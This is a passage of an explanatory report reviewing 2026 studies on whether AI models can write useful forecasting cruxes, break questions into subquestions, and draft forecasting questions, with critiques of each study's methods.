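Dai and colleagues also checked whether knowing a crux's answer helped predict the outcome. They gave three other AI models the news from before each window and asked for a forecast, then revealed one crux and how it resolved and asked again. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176.

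The improvement is useful, but the forecasters saw a fact from the future, and almost any relevant fact might have helped. Cruxes from all eight models improved the Brier score, including those from the five models that did not significantly beat random timing. A better baseline would have been forecasters who saw an ordinary news report from the same window.

GPT-5.4's cruxes helped only a little, even though they had the third-highest market score. The researchers read them and found that many of the high-scoring ones were about announcements or intentions, not actions. Such news can move a price without being strong evidence about the final outcome.

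The researchers also compared the cruxes' answers directly with the markets' outcomes. Cruxes resolved Yes for 32.4% of the markets that resolved Yes and 29.5% of those that resolved No, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap was 11 or 12 points for each of the top three models, though none was statistically significant by itself.

This check probably understates how informative the cruxes were. A Yes answer to a crux can make the outcome less likely, as when an airline raises new money and avoids bankruptcy. These cruxes are just as useful to a forecaster, but in the total they offset the ones where a Yes makes the outcome more likely.

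### Can a model foresee its own disagreements?

When the same AI model forecasts an event several times, its forecasts and reasons vary. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could predict what its forecasts would disagree about. They define a crux as a question on which the forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed their conclusions.

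They used 59 games from the US college basketball tournament and 15 events from Metaculus. For each, they asked a model to name the cruxes before it saw any forecasts. They then had a model compare finished forecasts in pairs and list where they disagreed. Finally, they took 25 cruxes from each list, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted how many groups included cruxes from both lists.

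| | Basketball games | Metaculus events |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of each event | 9 | 29 or 30 |
| Groups with cruxes from both lists | 13.4% | 39.9% |
| Same figure after shuffling the lists | 39.2% | 70.9% |
| Events below their own shuffled figure | 55 of 59 | 13 of 15 |

Shuffling means dividing all 50 cruxes into two lists at random. If the model had predicted the disagreements well, its list would have overlapped with the other about as much as two shuffled lists do. The actual overlap was much lower, which shows that the lists were about different things.

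For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive. One real disagreement was about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The predicted cruxes were often vaguer than the real disagreements, but this only partly explained the mismatch. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific cruxes, the overlap stayed at about 17%.

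Looking at one finished forecast worked better. In basketball, the overlap was 18.8%, compared with 25.1% after shuffling, and on Metaculus it was no worse than after shuffling. So anyone who wants to know what an AI forecast depends on should read at least one forecast, and preferably compare several, before trusting the model's own list.

These results are less informative about whether AI can find good warning signs. Many of the disagreements were about things that had already happened, and some arose because one forecast drew on a report that another did not. On Metaculus, the model that predicted the cruxes did not have access to the web searches behind the forecasts. Reber and colleagues also used small models to predict the cruxes and counted every crux equally, so the cruxes the models missed may not have mattered much.

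### Breaking a question into parts

A crux may also help before anyone knows its answer, by making a forecaster think about the parts of a problem. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested this at FutureSearch in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions about events in late 2025. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast.

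The Brier score improved from 0.141 without subquestions to 0.132 with them. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with subquestions did better in 94.4% of the samples. They call the improvement significant, but it falls just short of the usual 95% standard.

It is also unclear why the forecasts improved. The forecasts with subquestions drew on more research, some of it from two days later, and were not compared with forecasts that had the same amount of extra research on the main question.

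The improvement came entirely from calibration error, which fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that did not. Useful new information would normally improve that separation, so the subquestions may instead have corrected a general bias toward high forecasts. On the full set of questions, the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, although only 29% of the events happened. If the subquestions only corrected this bias, simply lowering the forecasts might have worked as well.

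### Could AI replace the expert interviews?

These studies do not show that it could, because none of them compared AI-written cruxes with experts' cruxes on the same questions. *CruxBench* included no human writers, so we cannot tell whether 0.016 bits is good or bad by human standards. GPT-3.5 beat conference attendees at writing cruxes in the small trial, but the attendees were not experts who had been interviewed at length.

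The questions also differ. A model writing about the Louvre theft had recent news and needed to look only a month ahead, while an expert on AI extinction has to imagine what might happen over decades, with few past cases to learn from. The researchers also could not use the same scoring method, because no actively traded market gives a meaningful price for extinction by 2100.

AI seems much closer to taking over question writing. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents draft 14,073 questions and used other agents to reject the weaker ones, which left 1,499. An expert checked 100 of these and found that three needed to be annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus, but the sample is so small that the rates could be equal.

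The filtering is probably important. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, describes questions about the war in Ukraine that four leading chatbots wrote for the forecasting company Good Judgment. ChatGPT tended to propose questions about UN Security Council action, which Russia can veto. Gemini's questions relied on exact casualty figures being available, and Claude set a 50% threshold for sanctions without explaining how to measure them. Adler, who leads the company's question writers, expected the models to improve, and newer ones may avoid these mistakes.

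AI could probably make question writing much cheaper for the Forecasting Research Institute and propose hundreds of extra cruxes. The institute would still need good judges, because a long list is of little use if a quick screening cannot identify the best cruxes.

The institute could test whether the interviews are still worthwhile by adding AI-written cruxes to its next survey without telling the judges which they are. It would need to screen both sets of cruxes the same way. For questions that resolve within a few months, it could also have experts write cruxes for the same Polymarket windows as the models and compare the price movements.
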